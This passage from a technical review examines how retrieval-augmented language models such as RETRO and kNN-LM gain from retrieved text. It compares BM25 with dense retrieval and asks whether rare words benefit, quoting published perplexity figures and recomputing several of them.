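The simplest explanation is that a model learns to use its neighbors once they contain the next words often enough, and that overlap with the query is a good sign that they do. Shared wording need not activate retrieval by itself. A stored chunk that shares more than half its tokens with the query is often a near-copy, and its continuation is likely to contain the next chunk, so the cap on overlap also removes many correct answers. The versions with the lowest caps may also have trained with many blanks in place of neighbors.

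The ability carries over to question answering, where copying is less obvious. After further training on instructions, the models answered items from Natural Questions using passages supplied with each question. Activated models gave about twice as many exactly correct answers as the others. A passage can be useful here without repeating half of the question, so the models learned more from close matches than how to continue them. However, the answers are short, and the model can usually copy them from the passage.

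Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann then tried to speed up the learning with paraphrases. They replaced one of the four retrieved chunks (two neighbors and their continuations), chosen at random, with a paraphrase of the query chunk. The best models now came close to their lowest perplexity after about 3,000 steps instead of 5,000. The version with a cap of 32, which had failed to learn before, began to learn after about 5,500 steps.

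Despite the saving, perplexity was worse with the paraphrases, reaching a low of 6.1 compared with 5.6 without them. The researchers suggest that paraphrases add noise and make the training text less varied. Each paraphrase also replaced a real retrieved chunk, and the models were tested without paraphrases.

These paraphrases shared a lot of wording with the query as well as its meaning, so the faster learning isn't clear evidence that shared meaning helps. Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann wanted significant overlap, and they told the language model that wrote the paraphrases to keep the length, the overall structure and the order of the information. Samuel and colleagues had instead asked for paraphrases with the words and sentences in a different order if possible.

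The paraphrases also restated text the model had already read, so they contained little new information about the next chunk. Perhaps they helped the model learn to line up its own text with a retrieved passage. That would fit the earlier result that the matching chunk makes the continuation more useful.

Overlap doesn't fully explain the effect either. The versions with high caps also learned faster, even though their paraphrases added few shared tokens. Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann conclude that the number of shared tokens is a useful proxy but "not the full story", and mention word order and the regularity of machine-written text as other possible factors. Separating wording from meaning would require training RETRO once with paraphrases that share few words with the query and once with passages that share its words but have a different meaning. No one appears to have published such a comparison.

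## Choosing neighbors by shared words instead of learned similarity

If RETRO gains mainly from words it can copy, a search that counts shared words should find better passages for it than a search that compares learned vectors. Doostmohammadi and colleagues tested this by changing only the search method. Their RETRO model had 630 million parameters and normally used Sentence-BERT vectors to search the same 52-billion-token collection that Norlund and colleagues used.

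### What the gain correlates with

Before changing the search, they measured how much retrieval lowered the perplexity of each chunk. They then correlated that reduction with the number of tokens the chunk shared with the retrieved passage and with how close the two embeddings were. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relation.

| Compared with the gain | Rank correlation | Linear correlation |
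|---|---|---|
| Shared tokens | 0.494 | 0.415 |
| Closeness of the embeddings | 0.328 | 0.134 |

The rank correlation is a better guide than the linear correlation, which a few very unpredictable chunks can dominate. In the linear correlation, a fall in perplexity from 200 to 100 counts ten times as much as a fall from 20 to 10, though the loss drops by 0.69 in both cases.

Because shared tokens and close embeddings tend to occur together (rank correlation 0.464), a partial correlation is more informative. It estimates how strongly x and y are related once their common relation to z is taken out:

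$$\rho_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{\rho_{xy}-\rho_{xz}\,\rho_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{xz}^2)(1-\rho_{yz}^2)}}$$

Based on the published figures, shared tokens have a correlation of about 0.41 with the gain when embedding closeness is held fixed, while embedding closeness has a correlation of only about 0.13 when shared tokens are held fixed. The count of shared tokens therefore already captures most of what the embeddings indicate about the gain. But that count includes the tokens that RETRO may have copied.

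### Swapping the search in RETRO

Searching with BM25 avoids that circularity, because the query contains only the chunk before the one RETRO has to predict. Doostmohammadi and colleagues switched to BM25 at test time, in a model trained only with neighbors found by Sentence-BERT.

| Search | Perplexity | Reduction from 14.00 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.00 | – |
| Sentence embeddings | 10.87 | 22% |
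| Sentence embeddings, re-ranked with BM25 | 10.46 | 25% |
| BM25 | 8.95 | 36% |

RETRO made better use of BM25's neighbors than of the embedding-based neighbors it had trained on. Its perplexity was 14.00 without retrieval, 10.87 with embeddings, and 8.95 with BM25. The 1.92-point drop from embeddings to BM25 is 17.7% of the perplexity with embeddings, 13.7% of the perplexity without retrieval, and 61% of the 3.13 points that embeddings had gained. In the published paper, Doostmohammadi and colleagues describe BM25's perplexity as 13.6% lower "compared to dense retrieval", but that figure fits only the drop as a share of 14.00. Measured in loss, the further improvement from BM25 is about three quarters of the improvement from embeddings.

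Searching a large collection with BM25 is slow, so the researchers also tried a cheaper method. They fetched the 1,000 nearest chunks by embedding and used BM25 to pick the best of those. This gained 0.41 points, or 21% of the 1.92 points available from a full BM25 search. (The paper's introduction puts the share at 24.7%, which doesn't match its own perplexities.)

Re-ranking with BM25 gains so little because the embedding search rarely finds the chunks that BM25 ranks highest. Of the top four chunks by BM25, 17.6% were among the 100 nearest by embedding, and only 22.1% were among the 1,000 nearest. Some chunks may be missing because the fast search program doesn't compare the query with every stored vector. The re-ranking version of BM25 was also cruder than the full one. It counted word pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000, whereas the full index had more than 50 million distinct words,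 and a rare surname loses much of its weight when it is split into common pieces.

An embedding represents 64 tokens in one vector, which may preserve the subject of a chunk but lose a surname or a date, whereas BM25 keeps every word. A passage of running text that repeats the surname is likely to use it again a few words later, and RETRO can copy it.

RETRO may still benefit from passages on the same subject. BM25 adds up the scores of all the shared words, and a passage that contained "Gauthier", "Pavia" and "Micaela" would almost certainly be about the singer in Khandelwal and colleagues' example. With a query of 64 tokens, shared rare words are a good sign of a shared subject. BM25 is also very good at finding near-copies, which Norlund and colleagues found to be common in this collection, and the paper doesn't give the perplexities with near-copies removed. The search that Rubin and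 Berant trained on the language model's own probabilities did better than BM25 on books.

### Retrieved text in the prompt

An ordinary language model can use retrieved text placed before its input, with no change to its design. Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, did this with models that had never trained with retrieval. Their system searched Wikipedia in 100-word passages, put the best one at the start of the prompt, and repeated the search every four tokens. They removed the WikiText-103 validation and test articles from the collection.

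BM25 lowered validation perplexity more than any of the three dense retrievers did. One of these averaged BERT vectors, as the original RETRO does. The other two, Contriever and Spider, were trained for search, but without labeled questions. Each retriever used its best query length, which was the last 32 tokens for BM25 and the last 64 for the dense retrievers. The researchers suggest that shorter queries give BM25 too little context, while longer ones give too little weight to the words nearest the prediction.

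The finding that BM25 does better therefore holds for two quite different ways of reading the passage. But BM25 was only the starting point for Ram and colleagues' best results. They took its top 16 passages and used a language model to choose among them. The model can't score the upcoming words, which are unknown, so it scores the last 16 tokens of the existing text, y′, given each passage d and the text before y′:

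$$\hat{d}=\arg\max_{d}\; p(y' \mid d,\ \text{text before } y')$$

One version picks the passage that would have best helped to predict the most recent text. Another uses a separate network, trained on examples from the WikiText-103 training text, to pick the passage that would best help to predict the following tokens. The table gives test perplexity on WikiText-103 for four sizes of GPT-2.

| Parameters | No retrieval | BM25's first choice | Chosen by a language model | Chosen by the trained network |
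|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 million | 37.5 | 29.6 | 28.6 | 26.8 |
| 345 million | 26.3 | 21.5 | 20.8 | 19.7 |
| 762 million | 22.0 | 18.1 | 17.6 | 16.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 20.0 | 16.6 | 16.1 | 15.4 |

The trained network increases BM25's gain by 35% to 38% at every size. All 16 candidates share words with the query, so something other than BM25's count must separate the useful ones from the rest. It might be meaning, word order, or which words the passages share near the end of the query. The network learned only which passages raise the probability of the next tokens, without labels explaining why.

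The gain also varies with the type of text. For the smallest GPT-2, BM25 lowered perplexity by 26% on court opinions and 9% on scientific papers. Legal writing repeats stock phrases and quotes earlier cases, so one would expect a larger gain there if repeated wording matters.

Larger and better-trained models gained less. The perplexity of LLaMA, a 2023 Meta model that had Wikipedia in its training text, fell from 9.9 to 8.8 with seven billion parameters and from 6.3 to 6.1 with 33 billion. On seven of nine benchmarks, *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) similarly estimates larger gains from retrieval for smaller models and for models with less training per parameter. The perplexity gains of 2023 are probably a poor guide to how much BM25 would help a current model.

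They may also be a poor guide to dense retrieval. In *Retro-li* (2024), a small RETRO-style model with BERT neighbors did worse than the same model without retrieval at every number of neighbors except five, and switching to Sentence-BERT improved it significantly. Doostmohammadi and colleagues found that BM25 beat Sentence-BERT, the better of those two embedding models. But embedding models have improved a great deal since, and no one appears to have compared BM25 with a 2025 or 2026 embedding model on perplexity.

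### Predicting from the longest exact match

A model can also do without learned similarity altogether. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built an n-gram model with no fixed n. It looks for the longest ending of the preceding text that occurs anywhere in a corpus and counts what came next. If s is that ending, the probability of a token y is

$$P_\infty(y \mid \text{text}) = \frac{\text{count}(s\,y)}{\text{count}(s)}$$

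In a trillion-token corpus, "Artificial Intelligence, A Modern" occurs 42 times, and the next token is "Approach" every time. Suppose a prompt reads "Our course uses Artificial Intelligence, A Modern", and "uses" never comes before that phrase in the corpus. The model drops "Our course uses", finds the 42 matches and gives "Approach" a probability of 42/42, or 1. A model that looked only at "A Modern" would have many more candidates for the next token.

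Tables of counts for phrases of every length would be impossibly large. Liu and colleagues instead use a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Occurrences of a phrase are then next to each other in the list, so the program can count them by finding only the first and the last. This takes about 20 milliseconds for a phrase of any length. The index takes seven bytes per token, far less than a kNN-LM's vectors.

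Using 360 billion tokens of the Pile, the model gave the correct next token a probability above one half in 47% of cases. A 5-gram model using the same corpus did so in 29%. Accuracy rose with the length of the match and passed 75% when the match reached 16 tokens, including the predicted one. For more than half of the tokens, the corpus contained only one continuation of the longest match, and that continuation was correct 75% of the time.

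The exact-match model gives many tokens a probability of zero, which would make its perplexity infinite, so Liu and colleagues mixed its predictions with those of neural models, as a kNN-LM does. They used one mixing weight when the corpus offered a single continuation and another when it offered several. They report improvement as the drop in perplexity divided by the neural model's perplexity minus 1, because a perfect perplexity is 1. This gives slightly higher percentages than the ordinary percentage reduction. The table shows both for the Pile's test text.

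| Language model | Corpus, in tokens | Perplexity alone | Perplexity mixed | Ordinary reduction | Distance to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.6 billion | 360 billion | 14.61 | 9.93 | 32% | 34% |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | 360 billion | 8.61 | 7.36 | 15% | 16% |
| Llama-2, 70 billion | 360 billion | 4.65 | 4.20 | 10% | 12% |
| Llama-2, 70 billion | 1.8 trillion | 4.65 | 3.95 | 15% | 19% |

These gains are much larger than the 0.2 points that Khandelwal and colleagues got from mixing in an n-gram model. Their corpus was about 3,500 times smaller than the Pile, and Liu and colleagues found that the gain grows roughly with the logarithm of corpus size. The cap on n matters too, because the median match was seven tokens long, counting the predicted token. A 5-gram model therefore discards usable context for at least half of the tokens, and the gap between 29% and 47% shows how much difference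 this makes on the same corpus. The separate mixing weights also let the combined model rely more on the matches that are usually right.

Another difference is that Khandelwal and colleagues counted n-grams in the text their neural model had trained on. GPT-2 had not trained on the Pile, so the matches could supply text that was new to it. GPT-Neo, which had trained on the Pile, gained about half as much. Even that smaller gain suggests that exact lookup recovers details that training doesn't store in the parameters.

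Some of the gain may come from leaked test text. Liu and colleagues removed a stored document if at least 80% of its 13-token sequences appeared in the evaluation text, but this filter, like RETRO's, misses partial copies. They therefore also tested Llama-2 13B on Wikipedia articles added between April and August 2023, after both parts of the corpus had been collected. By their measure, the gain was between 0% and 6%, depending on the month, compared with 23% for the same model and corpus on the Pile. The Pile includes code and other repetitive text, so leakage may not explain the whole difference. When a second program set the mixing weight for each token from the lengths and frequencies of the matches, the gain on the new articles was between 3% and 20%. Drozdov and colleagues had also found that a kNN-LM improves when its mixing weight depends on the quality of the match.

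Exact matching also beat kNN-LM on the SILO models. On Wikipedia, it lowered one model's perplexity from 20.02 to 11.84, while kNN-LM lowered it to 14.5. But the kNN-LM searched at most 1.2 billion tokens, so the comparison mostly shows that an index that needs few resources allows a much larger corpus. Despite the lower perplexity, the combined model sometimes picked an irrelevant token while generating text in preliminary tests, then went off topic.

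### Adding fuzzy matches

Exact matching fails on a typo or a small rewording. In *Interpretable Language Modeling via Induction-Head Ngram Models*, Kim, Mantena and colleagues (2024) extended Liu and colleagues' model with a search through the preceding text that accepts inexact matches. They based the search on the induction head, an attention head found in ordinary transformers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes such a head as searching for an earlier occurrence of the current token and making the token that followed it more likely.

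Kim and colleagues call two stretches of text a and b similar if a language model would continue them in the same way:

$$s(a,b)=\exp\bigl(-\text{JSD}(P_{\text{next}}(a),\,P_{\text{next}}(b))\bigr)$$

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Running a large model on every stretch would be slow, so the researchers trained a network of three or four layers to turn each stretch into a vector, and estimate s from the cosine between the vectors. Every earlier stretch then votes for the token that followed it, with weight s:

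$$P_{\text{fuzzy}}(y)=\frac{\sum_{j:\,v_j=y} s(a_j,q)}{\sum_j s(a_j,q)}$$

Here q is the end of the text so far and vⱼ is the token that came after stretch aⱼ. This calculation is nearly the same as the vote in a kNN-LM. For vectors of length 1, Kim and colleagues' estimate of s equals exp(−5d), where d is the squared distance, so their method differs mainly in searching the current text instead of a datastore and in using vectors trained for the purpose.

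In one example, someone writes about submitting a paper "to international conference on learning representations", mentions "another international conference on deep learning", and then writes "I chose international conference on". In the large corpus, the most common next word is "information", which follows that phrase in 18 of 30 matches. Exact matching within the text gives a tie between "learning" and "deep". The fuzzy search breaks the tie in favor of "learning", because the earlier passage leading to "learning" has a similarity of 0.98, while the one leading to "deep" has a similarity of 0.76.

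The full model compares the longest exact matches in the corpus and in the current text and uses the longer one, or the one in the current text if they tie. If neither is longer than eight or nine tokens, depending on the tokenizer, it uses fuzzy matching instead. The table gives the percentage of tokens for which the top prediction was right on BabyLM, a small collection of mostly simple English, and on two larger collections.

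| Method | BabyLM | FineWeb | The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match in the preceding text | 37.0 | 19.6 | 32.6 |
| Fuzzy match in the preceding text | 42.7 | 28.3 | 38.5 |
| Longest match in 383 billion tokens of the Pile | 33.5 | 39.3 | 49.2 |
| Combined model | 49.4 | 38.0 | 50.3 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 62.2 | 57.1 | 64.4 |

Fuzzy matching improves on exact matching within the same text by six to nine points, mainly where the exact match is shorter than three tokens. On FineWeb, however, the combined model did slightly worse than the longest match alone. A corpus that resembles the test text supplies longer matches, so using 19 million tokens of BabyLM text gave a higher score on the BabyLM test (39.0%) than using 383 billion tokens of the Pile.

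Like hidden-state distance, the learned part of this model can place two texts close together because they lead to the same next word, even if their subjects differ. It therefore doesn't measure meaning in the ordinary sense. The gain from fuzzy matching shows that requiring exact wording excludes some useful neighbors, but those neighbors may not mean the same as the query.

Transformers may learn to do something similar on their own. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit can give partial weight to inexact matches. It also finds that trained models use this to combine evidence from shorter and longer contexts, much as classical n-gram models do.

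### Where learned similarity does better

When a model continues a text, the query is a stretch of prose, and the most useful passage is often one with similar phrasing. Perplexity averages over every token, including stock phrases and repeated names. In question answering, however, the question may share few words with the passage that answers it, and only the answer's few tokens are scored.

Dense retrievers trained on questions can therefore beat BM25 easily. In the comparison on Natural Questions in *Rankify* (2025), the first passage from the dense retriever MSS-DPR contained the answer 50.2% of the time, compared with 23.5% for BM25. Ram and colleagues switched to a dense retriever, DPR, for question answering. Putting two of its passages in the prompt raised LLaMA-13B's score on Natural Questions from 12% to 31%. They didn't report a run with BM25, so the gain is better evidence for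 using retrieval than for choosing DPR over BM25.

*From Retrieval to Generation* (2025) reports weaker results for BM25 on the same questions. Six language models answered them using a document that another model had written. Adding BM25 passages improved four models' scores by 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points and lowered the other two models' scores by 1.3 and 3.3 points.

With newer embedding models, whether BM25 or dense retrieval does better depends heavily on the collection. *RARE* (2026) tested how much of the information needed for a question appears in the top ten results. Embedding models beat BM25, but their lead was smaller on financial, legal and patent text, where passages overlap more. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) found that BM25 beat dense retrieval on questions about company documents. Those questions contain exact names and terms, and the collection includes decoys that are close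 in meaning but factually wrong. BM25 kept its lead in two tests with reworded questions, scoring 63.9 and 60.1, compared with 51.8 and 49.9 for dense retrieval. In *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a study of Indian regulations, BM25 did better on two documents and dense retrieval on the other two.

The two kinds of search also continue to find different passages. In *SciRet* (2026), the top ten results from BM25 and from a dense retriever had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.213, which means the two lists shared roughly three or four documents. The results differed more in RETRO, where most of BM25's top four weren't among the 1,000 nearest by embedding, but that search covered a much larger collection.

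Combining the two searches' result lists can give better results than either search alone, whichever one is stronger. *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026) tested this for Modern Greek. On the kind of text its dense model was trained for, the dense model scored 0.667, BM25 scored 0.585 and the combination scored 0.680. On other text, BM25 scored higher than the dense model, and the combination beat BM25 by 0.027.

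Doostmohammadi and colleagues measured only RETRO's perplexity on existing text. Their result is good evidence that BM25 finds passages that help RETRO continue a text. They note that they did not test whether the same passages would help it answer questions.

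## Which words benefit from retrieval

Retrieval can lower perplexity by improving a model's predictions of names, ordinary words, or both. Measurements published since 2022 only partly support the assumption, made by many researchers, that names, facts and rare words benefit most. The reasoning behind this assumption is that a datastore keeps them exactly, while a model's parameters may not.

### Hand-picked cases

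For the kNN-LM, the belief comes from Khandelwal and colleagues, who based it on hand-picked cases where retrieval had worked well. Such cases can't show how often retrieval helps or which words it helps with.

The five printed cases are poor examples of rare next words, because the rare part is usually in the context. The next words are "development", "honour", "1998", "Carmen" and "develops", and only "Carmen" is a name. "Development" is an ordinary word, but its context is about Joseph Warbrick's rugby team, which few texts discuss.

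*MLP Memory* repeated the belief in 2025, also with selected examples. In one, the text mentions "Brigadier General Joseph S." and the next word is "Bradley". The language model gives this name a probability of 0.01, and the table lists 0.74 for the kNN-LM. With the usual mixing weight of 0.25, retrieval couldn't raise a probability of 0.01 above 0.26, so the 0.74 is either the probability from the neighbors alone or the result of a much larger mixing weight. On common words such as "in" and "and", the kNN-LM does much worse than the language model alone.

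### Gains by part of speech

Drozdov and colleagues ran an automatic part-of-speech tagger over the WikiText-103 validation text and calculated perplexity with and without retrieval for each category with more than 1,000 words. Retrieval improved perplexity in all of them. It helped most in the six categories that the model predicted worst by itself: adjectives, adverbs, nouns, numbers, proper nouns and verbs.

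Adjectives had a perplexity of 105.37 without retrieval, and retrieval lowered it by 16.3%, compared with 10.6% for the text as a whole. Much of this difference comes from how hard adjectives are to predict. In terms of loss, the reductions are

$$\frac{-\ln(1-0.163)}{\ln 105.37}\approx 3.8\% \qquad \frac{\ln(17.96/16.06)}{\ln 17.96}\approx 3.9\%$$

for adjectives and for all words. Retrieval therefore removed about the same share of the loss in both cases, and adjectives simply had more loss to remove.

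Drozdov and colleagues conclude that retrieval helps with more than factual knowledge and that no single category dominates. The pattern also depends on the text. Adjectives gained much less in the books of PG-19 than in Wikipedia.

Part of speech is a poor measure of rarity, since proper nouns include both "London" and "Warbrick", and adjectives include both "new" and "rufescent". These results therefore don't show whether rare words gain more than common ones, but they do count against the idea that retrieval helps only with names.

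### Most predictions get worse

Retrieval can produce an average gain for every part of speech while making most words harder to predict. Wang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, counted how often retrieval raised the probability of the correct token. On WikiText-103, with a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 model, retrieval raised it for only 42% of tokens and lowered it for the other 58%. Retrieval didn't help a majority of tokens in any part of speech, and for verbs, pronouns and adjectives the share it helped was below 40%. So adjectives can have one of the largest average gains even though retrieval lowers the probability of most of them.

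This is possible because retrieval never adds more than 0.29 to the loss on a token at the usual mixing weight. Perplexity fell from 14.8 to 12.6 in this experiment, which is a reduction in loss of 0.16 per token. The tokens that gained must therefore have gained, on average, between

$$\frac{0.16}{0.42}\approx 0.38 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.16+0.58\times 0.29}{0.42}\approx 0.78$$

depending on how much the others lost. In other words, retrieval typically multiplied the probability of the correct token by somewhere between 1.5 and 2.2 when it helped.

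Wang and colleagues print two predictions that retrieval harmed, both for common words. In one, a musician describes art as breaking down the divisions between "people", and retrieval lowers the probability of that word from 0.26 to 0.23. In the other, "It took the team until the middle of the season" continues with "to", and the probability falls from 0.78 to 0.64. The mixing formula implies that the neighbors gave "people" a probability of about 0.14 and "to" about 0.22, so they supported the correct words, but less strongly than the model did.

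### Effects on generated text

Wang and colleagues also tested whether retrieval improves the text a model writes. They compared two kNN-LMs and TRIME, a similar model that learns to use retrieval during training, with versions that didn't search a datastore. Each model read the first 128 tokens of each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages and wrote the next 256.

The evaluation used several metrics. MAUVE measures how closely a collection of generated text resembles human text. Lower perplexity under GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, suggests more fluent writing. Name overlap compares the names in the generated text with those in the real continuation.

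| Model | MAUVE, without → with retrieval | GPT-3 perplexity | Name overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN-LM built on GPT-2 | 77.7 → 79.2 | 13.1 → 14.8 | 14.2 → 13.1 |
| Original kNN-LM | 89.5 → 90.7 | 20.4 → 28.9 | 12.1 → 9.8 |
| TRIME | 90.6 → 87.3 | 22.2 → 23.8 | 11.3 → 9.8 |

Name overlap fell for all three models, though it would probably rise if retrieval were especially good at supplying the right names. The test is harsh because a sensible continuation can mention different people from the original. The results on PG-19 were also mixed, but retrieval had barely improved perplexity there (from 28.9 to 28.2).

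Three English teachers and editors then compared 45 pairs of continuations. They preferred the continuation written without retrieval 51% of the time, found 37% of the decisions difficult, and all three agreed on only 17 pairs. This rules out a large improvement from retrieval, but with so few pairs and so little agreement, the comparison could easily have missed a small one.

Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that many slightly worse predictions cancel out a few much better ones. This doesn't show up in perplexity, which uses logarithms. Raising the probability of a correct word from 0.001 to 0.25 reduces the loss by 5.5, enough to offset about 28 falls like the one from 0.78 to 0.64. When a model generates text, however, it chooses words according to their probabilities. The large gain gives it a 25% chance of picking a good word it would almost always have missed,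 while each of the 28 falls makes it 14 percentage points less likely to pick a word that fits.

The second explanation is that the search gets less reliable as the model writes, because more of the query is the model's own text, which may differ from anything in the datastore. The researchers found some support for this: as the text grew longer, the next-word distribution from the retrieved neighbors spread out faster than the model's own distribution. They didn't test either explanation by changing how retrieval works during writing. They also found that the mixing weight with the lowest perplexity isn't necessarily the one with the best MAUVE score.

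### Rare target tokens

Nishida and colleagues tested the belief about rare words most directly, sorting target tokens by how often they occur in the datastore. They built a new test set from WikiText-103 articles with a high proportion of word sequences that occur only once. They compared the average probability that the neighbors' vote assigned to the correct token with the average that GPT-2 XL assigned to it.

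| Occurrences of the target token in the datastore | Share of the test text | Neighbors' vote compared with the model | Target found among 1,024 neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 0.3% | Much lower | Less than half the time |
| 10 to 999 | 12.7% | Much lower | More than half the time |
| 1,000 to 99,999 | 42.9% | Lower | More than half the time |
| 100,000 or more | 44.1% | Similar or higher | Nearly always |

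The same pattern appeared when they sorted tokens by frequency in a copy of GPT-2's training text, and in two smaller versions of GPT-2. Changing the number of neighbors didn't remove it, and raising the temperature made it worse for the rarest third of the vocabulary.

Four of their examples show the difference for individual words. The probabilities are averages over the word's occurrences in the test text.

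| Word | Occurrences in the datastore | Neighbors' vote | Model | Found among 1,024 neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| intoxicated | 5 | 0.137 | 0.518 | 60% |
| FreeBSD | 6 | 0.029 | 0.320 | 52% |
| recommendation | 966 | 0.016 | 0.309 | 57% |
| song | 67,141 | 0.525 | 0.421 | 99% |

Nishida and colleagues conclude that a kNN-LM mainly helps predict frequent tokens and doesn't improve predictions of rare ones. Wang and colleagues found that retrieval harms predictions for most tokens, and Nishida and colleagues add that these tokens are mostly rare. That is true only if "rare" is defined broadly, because tokens with fewer than 1,000 occurrences make up just 13% of their test text. The harmed majority must include many fairly common words, such as "people" and "to" in the printed examples.

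The comparison also has an important limitation, which the researchers mention briefly. Perplexity depends on the logarithm of each probability, so a vote that is worse on average can still lower perplexity. Suppose a rare name occurs twice in a test text, and the neighbors predict it only the second time.

| | Model | Neighbors' vote | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| First occurrence | 0.6 | 0 | 0.45 |
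| Second occurrence | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.126 |
| Average probability | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Average loss | 3.71 | – | 1.44 |

The neighbors' average probability is lower than the model's, but mixing the two cuts the loss by more than half. Nishida and colleagues report perplexity only for the whole text, so we don't know whether retrieval raises or lowers it for rare tokens. They show that the neighbors beat the model on a smaller proportion of rare tokens than of frequent ones, but not by how much.

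GPT-2 splits most unusual names into pieces, many of which are common, so a rare word may not produce rare tokens. The original kNN-LM predicted whole words. It had also trained on the text in its datastore, whereas GPT-2's training text left out Wikipedia. Nishida and colleagues leave models that have trained on their datastore to future work.

Retrieval helped much less on the new test set than on the original one. It lowered perplexity from 17.30 to 15.68 on the new set and from 14.37 to 10.74 on the original, which correspond to loss reductions of 0.10 and 0.29. The researchers think the gain was smaller because the new set has more rare tokens, but tokens with fewer than 1,000 occurrences rose only from 8% to 13% of the text. Even if retrieval had hurt the predictions of these extra tokens as much as possible, and they had replaced tokens with an average gain, the overall gain would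 have shrunk by only about 0.03. The selection also favored articles that share few phrases with the rest of the collection. This probably reduced the gain more than the rare tokens did, given what Drozdov and colleagues found when they deleted long matches.

### Why the search misses rare words

A token with five entries in the datastore can account for at most five of the 1,024 neighbors. If all neighbors had equal weight, its share of the vote would be less than 0.5%. To get a large share, its entries must be much closer to the query than the other neighbors, and often they aren't. "Recommendation" was among the neighbors in 57% of cases but received only 1.6% of the vote on average.

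Using fewer neighbors would give each entry a larger share, but the search would miss the word more often. With 16 neighbors, it usually missed tokens that occurred fewer than 10,000 times. Nishida and colleagues suggest giving rare target tokens extra weight, much as TF-IDF does for rare words in a text.

For each token, they also measured the distances from its keys to their average position, then divided the standard deviation of those distances by the mean. This ratio was higher for rare tokens, and they conclude that the keys of rare tokens are more thinly spread. But the ratio measures how uneven the distances are, not how large they are, so it would stay the same if every distance doubled.

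Compression may make the problem worse. To save space, the datastore keeps each key of 1,600 numbers in 64 bytes, so the search works with approximate vectors. The approximation was less accurate for rare tokens, and tokens with larger errors gained less from retrieval. But the correlation was only −0.20, and rarity could cause both the errors and the smaller gains. Xu, Alon and Neubig had found that an exact search didn't improve overall perplexity, though an average over all tokens could hide an improvement on rare ones.

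Retrieval can help with rare words when the word to search for is already known. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) tests whether small language models can tell a sensible use of a rare word from a wrong one. Adding a training sentence that contains the word improved almost all the models' scores on words that occurred fewer than eight times in training, but usually lowered their scores on more frequent words. A kNN-LM can't search this way because the rare word is what it has to predict.

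### Rare contexts and common targets

These results are easier to reconcile if we separate the rarity of the context from the rarity of the next word. In the Warbrick example, a rare name in the query helps the search find the right passage, but the passage raises the probability of "development". In a list sorted by target frequency, this would correctly appear as a success on a fairly common word, but someone reading the example would also be right to see it as help with an obscure fact.

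Nishida and colleagues checked whether rare contexts tend to come before rare targets. They found almost no correlation between the frequency of the target token and the frequency of the one to five tokens before it (−0.12 for one token and −0.02 for five). They also found that retrieval had no special advantage after rare three-token sequences.

This second result doesn't rule out an advantage from rare names, because the name may come much earlier than the last five tokens, as it does in the Warbrick query. A count of only those five tokens would classify that context as ordinary.

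*Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* provides some evidence that retrieval helps when the surrounding words are rare. The researchers gave language models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and checked which sentence each model assigned the higher probability. They sorted the pairs by the average frequency of the sentences' content words. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for GPT-2 XL, without and with retrieval.

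| Construction | Rare words | Common words |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | 71% → 83% | 96% → 95% |
| Questions with words such as "who" or "what" | 69% → 74% | 93% → 93% |
| Relative clauses | 41% → 70% | 89% → 95% |

Retrieval helped most with rare words, the opposite of what Nishida and colleagues found. But this test measured rarity across the whole sentence, and the word that decides the answer can be very common. For example, a sentence about marmosets may be right or wrong depending only on whether the verb is "is" or "are". The two studies also used different numbers of neighbors. This test used 16, and performance on sentences with rare words was worse with 1,024.

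The useful neighbors in this test often shared a sentence structure with the query. On sentences with rare words, randomly chosen neighbors that included the right structure did at least as well as the closest neighbors without it. Searching with word vectors that represent meaning but not word order usually gave little or no benefit. The test couldn't fully separate structure from meaning, but the result suggests that a neighbor can help with a common word even if it shares neither the query's topic nor its rare words.

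All of these experiments used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the gain from retrieval shrinks as models grow. Xu, Alon and Neubig found that retrieval lowered perplexity by 2.29 points for GPT-2 small, 1.18 for medium and 0.80 for large. No one appears to have published the gains for rare and common words in a current model.

### Names shared by the query and its neighbor

If rare names in the context guide the search, the most heavily weighted neighbors should often mention the same people, places or works as the query. No one appears to have measured how often they do. Part-of-speech results describe the word being predicted, not the names in the two contexts. Wang and colleagues tested name overlap only between generated text and the real continuation.

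The measurement would be fairly simple. A program could list the names in each context and add up the weights of the neighbors that share at least one with the query:

$$S(x)=\sum_{i:\;\text{names}(x)\,\cap\,\text{names}(c_i)\neq\varnothing} w_i$$

S is 0 if no neighbor shares a name with the query and 1 if every neighbor does. Khandelwal and colleagues print five cases. Based on the neighbors shown, S is above 0.9 for Warbrick, Anzac Day and the U2 tour, and at least 0.52 for Bizet. For the mushroom, it is at least 0.05 if the name of its genus counts. These cases were hand-picked, so they may not be typical.

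Interpreting an average of S over a whole test text requires knowing how often contexts on the same subject share a name. Two articles about New Zealand rugby will probably both mention New Zealand, regardless of what the search responds to. It would also help to report separately the cases where the next word is a name and the cases where the neighbors share a name but support the wrong word.

Even a high S wouldn't show that the search matched the contexts because of the name, since passages about Warbrick share a subject as well as a name. A better test would replace "Warbrick" in the query with another surname, leave everything else the same and search again. If the passage about Warbrick dropped far down the list, that would show that the search depends on the name. No one appears to have published this test for a kNN-LM either.

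## Neighbors that match in wording but mislead in meaning

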